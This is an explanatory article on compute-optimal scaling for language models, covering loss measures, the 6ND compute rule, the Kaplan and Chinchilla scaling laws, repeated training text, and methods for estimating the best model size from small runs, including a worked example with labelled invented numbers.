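# Choosing Model Size for a Given Amount of Training Text: Compute-Optimal Scaling and Its Limits

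## Model size, training text and compute

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Before training one, a developer must decide how large to make the network and how much text to train it on. A larger network can capture more of the patterns in language, and more text contains more patterns to capture, but both require more computation, and text is scarce in many languages and subjects. Compute-optimal scaling is the study of how to divide a given amount of computation between network size and text. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind quantified this tradeoff between 2020 and 2022, and most later work extends or disputes their results.

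### What a model learns from text

Models acquire most of their knowledge in pre-training, the first stage of training. The network takes a passage and outputs probabilities for what comes next. The training program compares these with what the passage contains, then slightly adjusts the network's numerical parameters so that the correct continuation would have received a higher probability. It repeats this over a very large collection of text, called a corpus. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct continuation is already in it.

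A model that reliably predicts how sentences end has learned something about grammar, word meanings and the world. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note in *Speech and Language Processing* that completing a sentence about the square root of 4 requires some arithmetic, and completing one about who wrote *A Room of One's Own* requires knowing a fact about Virginia Woolf.

A tokeniser is a program that cuts text into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks drawn from a vocabulary that usually holds tens of thousands of entries. The corpus used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words, which came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

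A model's size is usually measured by N, its number of parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, nearly all parameters are in large matrices. Kaplan and colleagues approximate N as 12 times the number of layers times the square of the width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network). A model with 12 layers of width 768 therefore has about 85 million parameters, not counting the table that turns vocabulary entries into lists of numbers. With 50,257 entries, the table adds another 39 million. Including it hardly changes the count for a model with many billions of parameters, but it raises the count for this small one by almost half, so two papers can give different sizes for the same small network.

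### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

Loss, L, measures how badly a model predicts the next token. At each position, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. L is the average over all positions, measured in nats. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/64. The losses are 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 4.16 nats, with an average of 2.08. The last token accounts for half of the total loss. Perplexity, which is easier to interpret, is e raised to the average loss, or e^2.08 ≈ 8. This means the model's average loss is the same as if it had chosen evenly among eight tokens at every step.

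*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) puts the loss of random guessing over a vocabulary of 50,000 at about 11 nats and that of a typical large model at around 2. Small differences on this scale still matter. Lowering the loss in the example by 0.1 nats reduces the perplexity from 8 to about 7.2.

Both measures depend on how the tokeniser cuts the text, and Jurafsky and Martin warn that this makes perplexities hard to compare between models with very different tokenisers. Bits per byte gets round the problem by spreading the loss over the bytes of the underlying text, which stay the same however one cuts it. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the formula:

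bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (L ÷ ln 2)

If the four tokens above take up 16 bytes, the result is 0.25 × 3, or 0.75 bits per byte. If a second tokeniser splits the same 16 bytes into eight tokens, and a second model gives the whole text the same probability as the first did, the second model's loss per token is 1.04 nats and its perplexity is 2.8. These figures look much better than the first model's, but both models score 0.75 bits per byte.

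Loss is a fairly good proxy for what users care about, such as correct answers. Finzi and colleagues note that ability on most individual tasks rises steadily as loss falls. Research on model size relies on this link and mostly reports loss alone.

### Why training costs about 6ND

The compute budget, C, is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) used in training. A simple rule estimates it from the parameter count, N, and the number of tokens the model processes during training, D, including repeats.

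Training on one token takes a forward pass, which produces the prediction, and a backward pass, which works out the correction. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the cost is 2 FLOPs per parameter. The backward pass starts from the error and moves back through the layers. At each layer it computes how the loss would change with that layer's weights, which costs 2 FLOPs per parameter, and how the loss would change with that layer's inputs, which costs another 2. The weights need the first result for their update. The layer before needs the second in order to repeat the calculation. Together the two passes cost 6 FLOPs per parameter per token:

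C ≈ 6ND

Kaplan and colleagues used this estimate in 2020. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model* by authors at Google DeepMind, derives it matrix by matrix.

DeepMind trained Gopher and Chinchilla with roughly the same compute but very different model sizes and amounts of text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12), or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs, which would take a machine sustaining a million billion operations a second about 6,800 days. The older Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the rule gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOPs. The paper puts Gopher's actual compute at 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs, so the rule's estimate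 is about an eighth too low.

The 6ND rule leaves out part of the compute used by attention, the step in which a transformer relates each token to the others in the passage. By the formula in How To Scale Your Model, this part adds a fraction equal to the passage length divided by eight times the width. A network of width 8,192 can take passages of about 64,000 tokens before the omitted compute equals the rest. At width 768, passages of 1,024 tokens already add 17 per cent, and passages of 4,096 tokens add two thirds. For small models, 6ND is therefore likely to be too low. The rule also assumes that every token passes through every parameter. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many parallel blocks, so for them N must count only the parameters each token uses.

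The formula multiplies N by D, so with C fixed, doubling a model's parameters halves the number of tokens it can be trained on.

### Repeated text, overfitting and weight decay

The formula treats fresh and repeated tokens the same. The number of unique tokens, U, is the size of the corpus with each token counted once, and k is the number of epochs, or full passes over the corpus, so D = kU. Ten epochs over a corpus of 200 million tokens make 2 billion training tokens and take exactly as much compute as one pass over 2 billion fresh tokens, but the two may not improve the model equally.

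Training loss measures how well a model predicts the text it trains on, while validation loss measures how well it predicts text held out of training. As long as no training text repeats, the two are nearly equal, because the model predicts each passage before learning from it. Hoffmann and colleagues could therefore use training loss as an unbiased estimate of the loss on unseen text.

When a model trains on the same text repeatedly, its training loss can fall without its predictions on new text improving. For example, if a web page gives the serial number of somebody's boiler, no model could predict the digits on the first pass. By the tenth, a model may have stored them, which lowers its training loss but doesn't help it predict any other page. Overfitting is learning such details in place of patterns that carry over to new text. It shows up as a training loss that keeps falling while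 the validation loss levels off and then rises.

Finzi and colleagues split a model's loss on new text into three parts. The first comes from randomness in the language itself, which no model could remove. The second is the model's failure to fit even its training text, because it is too small or was trained too little. Overfitting appears in the third, the generalisation gap, which is how much worse the model does on new text than on its training text. In models that have seen their training text only once or a few times, this gap is very small compared with the other two parts.

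The simplest way to limit overfitting is to stop training when the validation loss stops falling. Kaplan and colleagues did this, but their formulas still fitted badly when they cut their corpus to about 20 million tokens. A full pass through that corpus took only 40 weight updates, and overfitting set in very early.

Regularisation limits how closely a model fits its training text, and weight decay is the form that matters most here. At every update, the training program shrinks each weight by a small fraction, in addition to the change computed from the text. That fraction is usually the learning rate (the size of each update step) times the weight-decay setting. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step removes one part in ten thousand. A weight that received no other updates would lose almost two thirds of its value in 10,000 steps. Patterns that recur throughout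 the corpus keep reinforcing the weights that encode them, while a single serial number reinforces its weights much less.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, describe 0.1 as the usual weight decay, carried over from older recipes. That setting can hurt performance when training text is limited. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a 257-million-parameter model repeatedly on 100 million unique tokens. The validation loss was 3.88 with weight decay at 0.1 and 3.42 with much stronger weight decay, which lowers perplexity from about 48 to about 31. They also tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs, so the stronger decay may not account for the whole gain. Still, models of the same size trained on the same text can do well or badly depending on these settings, which complicates any claim that a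 model was too large for its data.

### Three meanings of "too large"

Such claims are common, and they run together three situations that call for separate answers.

| Situation | What the developer can choose | What "too large" means |
|---|---|---|
| Compute is fixed, fresh text is unlimited | N and D, with 6ND = C | For the same compute, a smaller model on more text would have reached a lower loss |
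| Text is fixed, compute is limited | N and k, with 6NkU = C | For the same compute, a smaller model and more epochs would have reached a lower loss |
| Text is fixed, compute is nearly free | N, k, weight decay and the other settings | A smaller model reaches a lower validation loss even when the developer tunes both as well as possible |

Large commercial developers have mostly worked with fixed compute and plentiful text. Hoffmann and colleagues observe that they often know their compute budget in advance, because they know how many processors they have and for how long. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses "budget" in this sense when it describes models with too few training tokens for their size as "too large for their token budget". Such models are undertrained, which is nearly the opposite of overfitted, because they have learned only a small part of what they could from the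 text.

When the corpus is fixed and compute is limited, extra compute can go into a larger model or more passes over the text (epochs). *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) compared these options by fixing the unique text at 100 million, 400 million or 1.5 billion tokens and putting increasing amounts of compute into either parameters or epochs.

Compute can also be so plentiful relative to the text that it stops being a constraint. For this case, Xu and colleagues define the problem as finding, for each N and U, the lowest validation loss that any choice of training settings can reach. The case is common with small corpora. Ten passes over 100 million tokens with a billion-parameter model take about 6 × 10^18 FLOPs, which the machine described earlier would finish in under two hours. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists non-English text among the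 kinds in acute shortage, along with good code, mathematics and medical writing. The largest developers may also reach the point where text is the constraint, since Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used for pre-training grows fourfold a year and the text on the web by about 3 per cent.

The best-known ratio in the field, roughly 20 training tokens per parameter, is optimal only for a fixed amount of training compute, as *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses. A billion-parameter model trained for ten passes over 100 million tokens has a ratio of 1, counting repeats, so it is far too large by that standard. But the standard assumes that the developer could instead train a smaller model on more fresh text, and a developer who has already used all the available text in the language can't do that.

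## The rule that parameters and training tokens should grow together

The first widely followed advice on dividing compute between parameters and text strongly favoured parameters. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.73. Compute is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, so training tokens grew as compute to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer following this advice would train a model about five times larger on about twice as much text.

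The advice was based on the finding that larger models reached a given loss after seeing fewer tokens. It was therefore more efficient to train a very large model and stop early, when its loss was about 10 per cent above its eventual level. Researchers more often trained to within about 2 per cent of that level. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model 2.7 times larger, stopped earlier, would reach the same loss with 65 per cent less compute. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data".

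As compute grows, this policy leaves models with very little text for their size. A thousandfold increase would multiply parameters by about 155 and training tokens by about 6.5, so tokens per parameter would fall 24-fold. The largest models of the next two years fit this pattern. Hoffmann and colleagues list five of them and attribute their similar amounts of training text to the 2020 advice and the example of GPT-3.

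| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG 530B | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |

MT-NLG 530B has three times as many parameters as GPT-3 and saw slightly less text.

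### Equal growth

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues reached a different answer after training over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. With each of three estimation methods, they found that N and D should both grow as about the square root of C. A fourfold increase in compute should therefore double both the model size and the amount of text, and a thousandfold increase should multiply both by about 32. Further experiments on a different collection of web text and on computer code gave nearly the same result.

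They also compared the two recommendations directly, at a budget of 10^21 FLOPs. The 2020 formulas gave an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters, and the new estimate gave 2.86 billion. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. By the 6ND rule, the smaller model had processed about 60 billion tokens and the larger one about 35 billion.

### A loss formula with three terms

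One of the three methods fits a formula for the loss, which also explains why equal growth might be optimal:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, call this form "arguably the most popular" for fitting scaling laws. Researchers choose the constants E, A, B, α and β so that the formula matches the measured losses.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which comes from the randomness in language itself.

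The second term, A/N^α, is the loss added because even the best possible transformer with N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor. The third term, B/D^β, is the loss added by limited training, because a real model makes a finite number of updates on a finite sample of text. The second term shrinks as N grows and the third as D grows, with diminishing returns set by the exponents. For simpler systems, theory suggests a value of 1/2 for α and at most 1/2 for β. The fitted values for language models are lower, so extra parameters and text reduce the loss more slowly than those values would imply.

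The constants published in 2022 came from a fitting run that stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots on a chart, and fitted the formula again:

L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, this gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97 nats. More than nine tenths of that is the floor, E. Doubling the parameters would cut the size term by 21 per cent, and doubling the tokens would cut the text term by 22 per cent. Halving either term takes about seven times as many parameters or tokens.

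The formula adds a term for model size to a term for the amount of text, so it assumes that extra text lowers the loss of a small model by exactly as much as that of a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this assumption on two sets of training runs, one of 404 and one of 134. Increasing N and D together lowered the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains. The formula was accurate when model size and text were moderately balanced, but was wrong by several per cent when one was far out of proportion to the other. Raising the sum of the two terms to a fitted power before adding E reduced the errors by a factor of 1.5 to 3, but made little difference on the original Chinchilla measurements.

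### Deriving the best split

With compute fixed, every increase in N reduces D. The 6ND rule gives D = C/(6N), and substituting this into the formula leaves N as the only choice:

L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

As N rises, the size term falls and the text term grows. At first the fall is larger, and later the growth is. The loss is lowest where the two exactly offset each other, which is where the derivative with respect to N equals zero:

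−αA/N^(α+1) + βB × (6/C)^β × N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and replacing C/(6N) with D gives a simpler condition:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Dividing each side by 100 gives roughly how much the loss falls with 1 per cent more parameters (left) or 1 per cent more tokens (right). Either change adds 1 per cent to the compute, so at the optimum a little extra compute lowers the loss by the same amount whether it goes to parameters or tokens. With the corrected constants, the left side is 0.018 for Gopher and the right side is 0.048, so extra text would have helped it nearly three times as much as extra parameters. For Chinchilla, both sides are about 0.028.

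Solving the condition for N and D gives the best size and the best amount of text for any budget:

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

E drops out because it is the same for every split. If α and β are equal, both exponents are 1/2, and N and D grow at the same rate. The fitted values of 0.348 and 0.366 give exponents of 0.51 and 0.49, so ten times the compute calls for 3.3 times the parameters and 3.1 times the tokens. In this formula, the 2020 exponent of 0.73 for model size would require β to be 2.7 times α, so the loss due to limited text would have to fall much faster with more tokens than the loss due to limited size falls with more parameters.

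The formula also shows how much worse a poor split is. The table compares five ways to divide the same compute, about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs, between parameters and training tokens (figures rounded).

| Parameters | Training tokens | Size term | Text term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 billion | 5.6 trillion | 0.132 | 0.045 | 1.994 |
| 35 billion | 2.8 trillion | 0.104 | 0.058 | 1.979 |
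| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 140 billion | 0.7 trillion | 0.064 | 0.097 | 1.978 |
| 280 billion | 0.35 trillion | 0.050 | 0.125 | 1.992 |

A model half or twice the best size has a loss only about 0.005 nats higher than the best model's, and one four times too large or too small has a loss about 0.02 nats higher. A developer therefore doesn't need to find the exact best size, but the penalty grows quickly further away from it.

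### Twenty tokens per parameter

Equal growth keeps the ratio of tokens to parameters constant, and the fitted constants put that ratio at about 20. Substituting D = 20N into the 6ND rule gives C = 120N², so the best model size is

N = √(C/120)

For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs, dividing by 120 and taking the square root gives about 69 billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, that means 1.4 trillion training tokens. The full solution with the corrected constants gives 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens.

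The rule also gives the text and compute that a model of a chosen size needs. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a model with 1 billion parameters needs 20 billion tokens and 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs. A model the size of GPT-3 needs 3.7 trillion tokens, about 12 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. A model with a trillion parameters would need 21 trillion tokens and about 220 times the compute used to train Gopher.

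The number 20 is approximate. The exponents in the corrected fit are slightly unequal, so its best ratio falls from about 23 at 10^20 FLOPs to 18 at Gopher's budget. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper were ambiguous, differing by up to 15 per cent depending on the method of counting. The best ratio stayed near 20 when they repeated the fit with each of three counts.

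Different training data can shift the best ratio further. Besiroglu and colleagues note that researchers at DeepSeek also found that parameters and tokens should grow roughly in proportion, but with a lower best ratio on higher-quality text. Videau and colleagues found that, as compute increased, the best ratio fell in one of their two sets of runs and rose in the other.

The ratio also depends on the tokeniser, because some tokenisers put more text in each token than others. Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, trained about 1,300 models whose tokens averaged between 1 and 12 bytes. At a given budget, the best number of tokens per parameter changed with token length, but the best number of bytes per parameter stayed at about 60. Sixty bytes is about 13 tokens with a common tokeniser that averages 4.57 bytes per token in English, and about 10 tokens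 with one that averages 6.16. They therefore advise developers who change tokenisers to keep the ratio of bytes to parameters the same. Their parameter counts leave out the tables that convert between tokens and the network's internal numbers, so their ratio isn't directly comparable with the original 20 tokens per parameter.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

The experiments behind the 2022 rule stopped at 16 billion parameters, so applying it to the largest models meant extrapolating. To test the extrapolation, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher. They estimated that the best size for that budget was between 40 billion and 70 billion parameters, and they chose the upper end. Chinchilla has the same number of layers as Gopher but half the width, so it has a quarter of the parameters. It was trained on more than four times as much text.

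| Test | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam-style questions in 57 subjects | 67.6% | 60.0% |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| RACE-h, reading comprehension | 82.3% | 71.6% |
| Natural Questions, factual questions answered from memory | 31.5% | 24.5% |
| LAMBADA, predicting the last word of a passage | 77.4% | 74.5% |

Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and lower in four, and it did worse on only four of the 62 BIG-bench tasks. It also scored higher than MT-NLG 530B on four of the five tests that allow a like-for-like comparison, and slightly lower on the fifth. MT-NLG 530B is more than seven times larger than Chinchilla and, by the 6ND rule, took nearly 50% more compute to train.

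Chinchilla also predicted text better than Gopher. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, its perplexity was 7.16 against Gopher's 7.75, a difference of about 0.08 nats. Hoffmann and colleagues give this result less weight than the exams, because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, which is more likely to include the test passages.

The corrected formula predicts a gap of only about 0.03 nats between Gopher and Chinchilla. It describes loss on the training mixture, so its prediction needn't match the gap on Wikipedia, but the models also differed in more than size and amount of training text. Chinchilla used a newer version of the training algorithm and stored a more precise copy of its weights during training. In a separate comparison at 680 million parameters, the newer set-up clearly beat Gopher's. Some of Chinchilla's advantage therefore probably came from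 better training methods, although the paper doesn't measure how much.

### Limits, and the assumption of fresh text

Hoffmann and colleagues point out that Chinchilla and Gopher were their only two comparable runs at large scale, and that they had none at intermediate sizes. Two runs can show that Gopher was too large for its budget, but not which size would have been best. A model with 50 billion or 100 billion parameters might have done as well as Chinchilla, and the formula predicts very small differences in that range.

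They also assumed that the best model size follows a single power law at every scale. In their measurements, it grew slightly more slowly than a power law at high compute, so the rule may still recommend models that are too large for the biggest budgets.

For anyone with a small corpus, the rule's most important assumption is that no text is repeated. The models used to estimate the rule trained on each token at most once. Chinchilla itself repeated a little text. Its 1.4 trillion training tokens included 1.24 passes over its main collection of web pages and 3.4 passes over Wikipedia, which supplied only about 1 per cent of the total.

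The formula treats repeated tokens the same as new ones, because D counts both. Xu and colleagues trained a 257-million-parameter model on 100 million unique tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that model needs 5.1 billion training tokens, or 51 passes over the corpus. The corrected formula predicts a loss of about 2.97 nats, the same as for one pass over 5.1 billion fresh tokens. The actual validation loss was 3.42, even with tuned settings. The corpus and tokeniser differed from DeepMind's, which may explain part of the gap, but a model would also be expected to learn less from repeated text than from fresh text.

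## Estimating the best model size from small training runs

The best ratio of tokens to parameters varies between set-ups. Wang (2026) reports a best ratio of about 10.5 for nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small open codebase for training language models. The estimate came from four compute budgets, each tried at six network depths. About 55 per cent of nanochat's parameters are in lookup tables that use no FLOPs, so part of the difference from a ratio of 20 may come from how one counts parameters.

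A developer planning a large run can make a similar estimate by training small models at several small budgets, finding the best size at each, and extending the trend to the large budget. Hoffmann and colleagues did this in three ways. All three assume that the best model size N and the best number of training tokens D are power laws in compute C, with N ∝ C^a and D ∝ C^b. Since C = 6ND, a and b add up to 1.

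### The lowest loss at each compute level

For this method, Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters. They trained each size four times, with the longest run planned to be 16 times the length of the shortest. Over each run, they lowered the learning rate by a factor of ten, following a cosine curve.

Each point on a training curve gives a loss and the compute C spent so far. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* smoothed the curves, interpolated between the recorded points, and compared all the runs at 1,500 levels of compute. At each level, it recorded the model size N and token count D of the run with the lowest loss. These lowest-loss points form the lower edge, or envelope, of all the curves. A straight line fitted to log N against log C has slope a, and the same fit for D has slope b. Both slopes were 0.50.

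At each compute level, the point with the lowest loss lay in the last 15 per cent of its run. Loss falls quickly as the learning rate drops towards the end, so the loss halfway through a long run is higher than the same model could have reached in a run with half the compute. The developer therefore needs runs that finish near every compute level of interest. The estimated best size is always one of the trained sizes, so it rises in steps as compute increases, and the steps are large if the trained sizes are widely spaced.

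### IsoFLOP curves

An isoFLOP curve plots loss against model size for runs that all use the same compute. The developer picks a compute budget C, trains models of several sizes N on C/(6N) tokens each, and looks for the size with the lowest loss. Hoffmann and colleagues did this at nine budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOPs.

Almost any smooth curve looks like a parabola near its minimum, so "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" fitted a parabola in log N to each curve and took its lowest point as the best model size for that compute budget. A power law fitted to the nine minima gave exponents of 0.49 for N and 0.51 for D. The same method with four budgets on other data gave exponents for N of 0.50 on C4, a collection of web pages, and 0.53 on computer code from GitHub.

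This is probably the most widely used of the three methods. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon among the method's users.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The losses and fitted sizes in this example are invented, but they are close to what the corrected loss formula predicts. Suppose a developer plans a training run of 9.6 × 10^21 FLOPs. That would take 111 days on a machine sustaining 10^15 operations a second, or two weeks on eight such machines.

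The developer begins with a budget of 6 × 10^18 FLOPs, which such a machine can complete in under two hours. N times D must then equal 10^18. The developer trains one model at each of five sizes, each double the last.

| Parameters | Training tokens | x (doublings from 200 million) | Validation loss (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 20 billion | −2 | 3.21 |
| 100 million | 10 billion | −1 | 3.09 |
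| 200 million | 5 billion | 0 | 3.03 |
| 400 million | 2.5 billion | 1 | 3.05 |
| 800 million | 1.25 billion | 2 | 3.14 |

A spreadsheet's least-squares fit gives the parabola

L = 0.0357x² − 0.018x + 3.033

A parabola px² + qx + r is lowest at x = −q/(2p), which is 0.018/0.0714, or 0.25. The best size is therefore 200 million × 2^0.25, or 238 million parameters, trained on 4.2 billion tokens. This is above the 200-million model, which had the lowest measured loss, because the larger models did better than the smaller ones.

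The developer then repeats the five runs at three more budgets, doubling all the sizes for each fourfold increase in compute.

| Compute (FLOPs) | Fitted best size (invented) | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10^18 | 122 million | 2.0 billion | 17 |
| 6 × 10^18 | 238 million | 4.2 billion | 18 |
| 2.4 × 10^19 | 455 million | 8.8 billion | 19 |
| 9.6 × 10^19 | 930 million | 17.2 billion | 18 |

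From the first row to the last, compute grows 64-fold and the best size 7.6-fold. Dividing log 7.6 by log 64 gives an exponent of about 0.49. A least-squares line through all four points gives 0.486:

N = 333 million × (C / 1.2 × 10^19)^0.486

The planned run uses 800 times the compute in the formula's denominator, and 800^0.486 is about 25.8. The predicted best model therefore has 8.6 billion parameters and is trained on about 186 billion tokens, or 22 tokens per parameter. The 20 small runs use 6.4 × 10^20 FLOPs in total, which is 7 per cent of the planned run's compute, or about a week on one machine.

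### Fitting the loss formula

A developer can fit the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to all the final losses at once, without finding a minimum at each budget, and calculate the exponents from the fitted α and β. Hoffmann and colleagues did this with the runs from both of their other methods. To keep a few odd runs from dominating the fit, they used the Huber loss, an error measure that squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size.

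This gave exponents of 0.46 for N and 0.54 for D. The formula fitted runs below 10^21 FLOPs less well, and the Huber loss treated many of them as outliers. The constants therefore mostly reflect the larger budgets, where the best size grew more slowly. The corrected constants give exponents of 0.51 for N and 0.49 for D.

Searching for five constants at once is difficult because very different values of A and B can fit almost equally well. Czech and colleagues recommend a simpler procedure. For any chosen α and β, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares finds their best values exactly. A short script then only has to try pairs of α and β, for instance 32 values of each, and refine the best pair.

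The formula fit uses every run, including those that match no chosen budget. It also makes better use of noisy data. When Czech and colleagues simulated experiments under ideal conditions, the exponents from isoFLOP parabolas had about eight times the variance of those from the formula fit. The formula could be fitted to the 20 runs in the invented example without any more training.

### How far the three answers differ

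The three exponents for N differ only slightly, but extrapolation magnifies the effect. This table gives the recommended number of training tokens under each of the 2022 fits for a small model and a large one.

| Method | Exponent for N | Tokens for 1 billion parameters | Tokens for 67 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss at each compute level | 0.50 | 20.2 billion | 1.5 trillion |
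| IsoFLOP curves | 0.49 | 20.0 billion | 1.7 trillion |
| Loss formula (original fit) | 0.46 | 27.1 billion | 4.1 trillion |

The methods can disagree much more. *Know, then Draw* (2026), a study of image generation, applied all three to its own runs and found exponents for N of 0.55 from the envelope, 0.45 from isoFLOP curves and 0.70 from the formula. At 10^20 FLOPs, within the measured range, the recommended sizes were 395, 378 and 513 million parameters, in the same order. At 10^22 FLOPs, about six times the largest budget with a usable isoFLOP minimum, the same power laws would give 5.0, 3.1 and 13 billion. All three methods can use the same runs, so trying each takes little extra work, and if they disagree widely, that is a reason to add runs at a larger compute budget before extrapolating.

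### Matching the learning-rate schedule to the run

Most training recipes raise the learning rate over a short warm-up and then lower it gradually. If a run stops before the schedule ends, the learning rate is still high and the final loss is worse than necessary. Hoffmann and colleagues found that performance clearly suffered when the schedule was more than 25 per cent longer than the run.

If every run has its own schedule, each model size must be trained from scratch for every budget. When the budgets double each time, the shorter runs together use about as much compute as the longest one, so the total roughly doubles. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested whether this extra compute is necessary. They found an exponent for N of 0.60 without separate schedules and 0.57 with a matched schedule for every run.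 Matching the schedules lowered the loss substantially but hardly changed which size was best. A developer who only wants the best size can therefore keep the learning rate constant after warm-up, train each size once, and record its loss as it reaches each budget.

*A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025), which covers models trained on written descriptions of molecules, uses a compromise that saves compute. The researchers made one long run per model size at a constant learning rate. At each required token count, they branched off a copy of the model and lowered its learning rate over a short final stretch. This gave them a model with a completed learning-rate decay for every isoFLOP point, without a separate full run for each.

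### Tuning the settings at each size

Poor training settings distort the estimate more than an unmatched schedule does. Porian and colleagues first gave every model a warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens, copied from the 2020 OpenAI study. At small budgets, the best number of training tokens was lower than this, so the small models never finished warming up. Setting the warm-up to one token per parameter reduced the exponent for N from 0.70 to 0.60.

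Batch size, the number of tokens processed before each weight update, caused a similar problem. With batches of about 524,000 tokens, the best small models received only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues therefore tuned the batch size, the learning rate and a smoothing setting of the training algorithm on models with 5 million to 108 million parameters. They fitted trends to the best values and used those trends to choose settings for larger models. Even without learning-rate decay, the exponent for N fell to 0.50 on one web corpus and 0.52 on another, in line with the Chinchilla result.

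Tuning helped small models most, and a developer with a modest budget trains only small models. Using an exponent of 0.60 instead of 0.50 nearly doubles the predicted model size when extrapolating over an 800-fold increase in compute, as in the invented example. The tuning runs used about as much compute as the scaling experiment, but a constant learning rate saved roughly the same amount.

### Spacing the sizes

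Fitting a parabola to find the minimum requires points on both sides of it. *Know, then Draw* accepts a minimum only if the budget has at least three sizes, the fitted curve bends upwards, and both the lowest measured loss and the fitted minimum fall strictly inside the range of sizes. *Scaling Collider Event Generation with Residual-Quantized Tokens* (2026), a particle-physics study, requires at least four points. Czech and colleagues discard any budget with fewer than six, which would rule out the invented example. Three points determine a parabola exactly, so a bad run can show up as a poor fit only when there are more than three.

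If the minimum falls at the edge of the range, the developer should train another size beyond that edge. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), another particle-physics study, added a smaller model because its isoFLOP curves were too flat.

The range should not be extremely wide either, because the loss curve is only roughly a parabola and points far from the minimum distort the fit. Czech and colleagues, using the constants published for Chinchilla, calculate an error of about 4 per cent when the sizes run from a sixteenth to 16 times the best one, and 0.3 per cent when they run from half to double. But being off-centre adds more error to a narrow range than to a wide one, and a developer doesn't know the best size in advance. Sizes from a quarter to four times the expected best, as in the invented example, are a reasonable compromise. Porian and colleagues covered a similar range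 with seven sizes per budget, each about 1.4 times the last, at between 1 and 100 tokens per parameter.

If the tested model sizes are off-centre by the same factor at every training budget, the estimated minima all shift together and the fitted exponent is unaffected. If the offset grows with the budget, the exponent is wrong too, and the error grows with extrapolation. Running the smallest budget first and centring the next budget's sizes on its minimum helps avoid this.

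### How many budgets

Hoffmann and colleagues used nine compute budgets for their main result, but the range of compute the budgets cover matters as well as their number. In the invented example, suppose random error shifts each of the four minima by about 10 per cent. The exponent then has a typical error of about 0.03, and the predicted model size for the planned run is off by about a quarter. If the four budgets covered a tenfold range of compute instead of a 64-fold one, the error in the exponent would be nearly twice as large.

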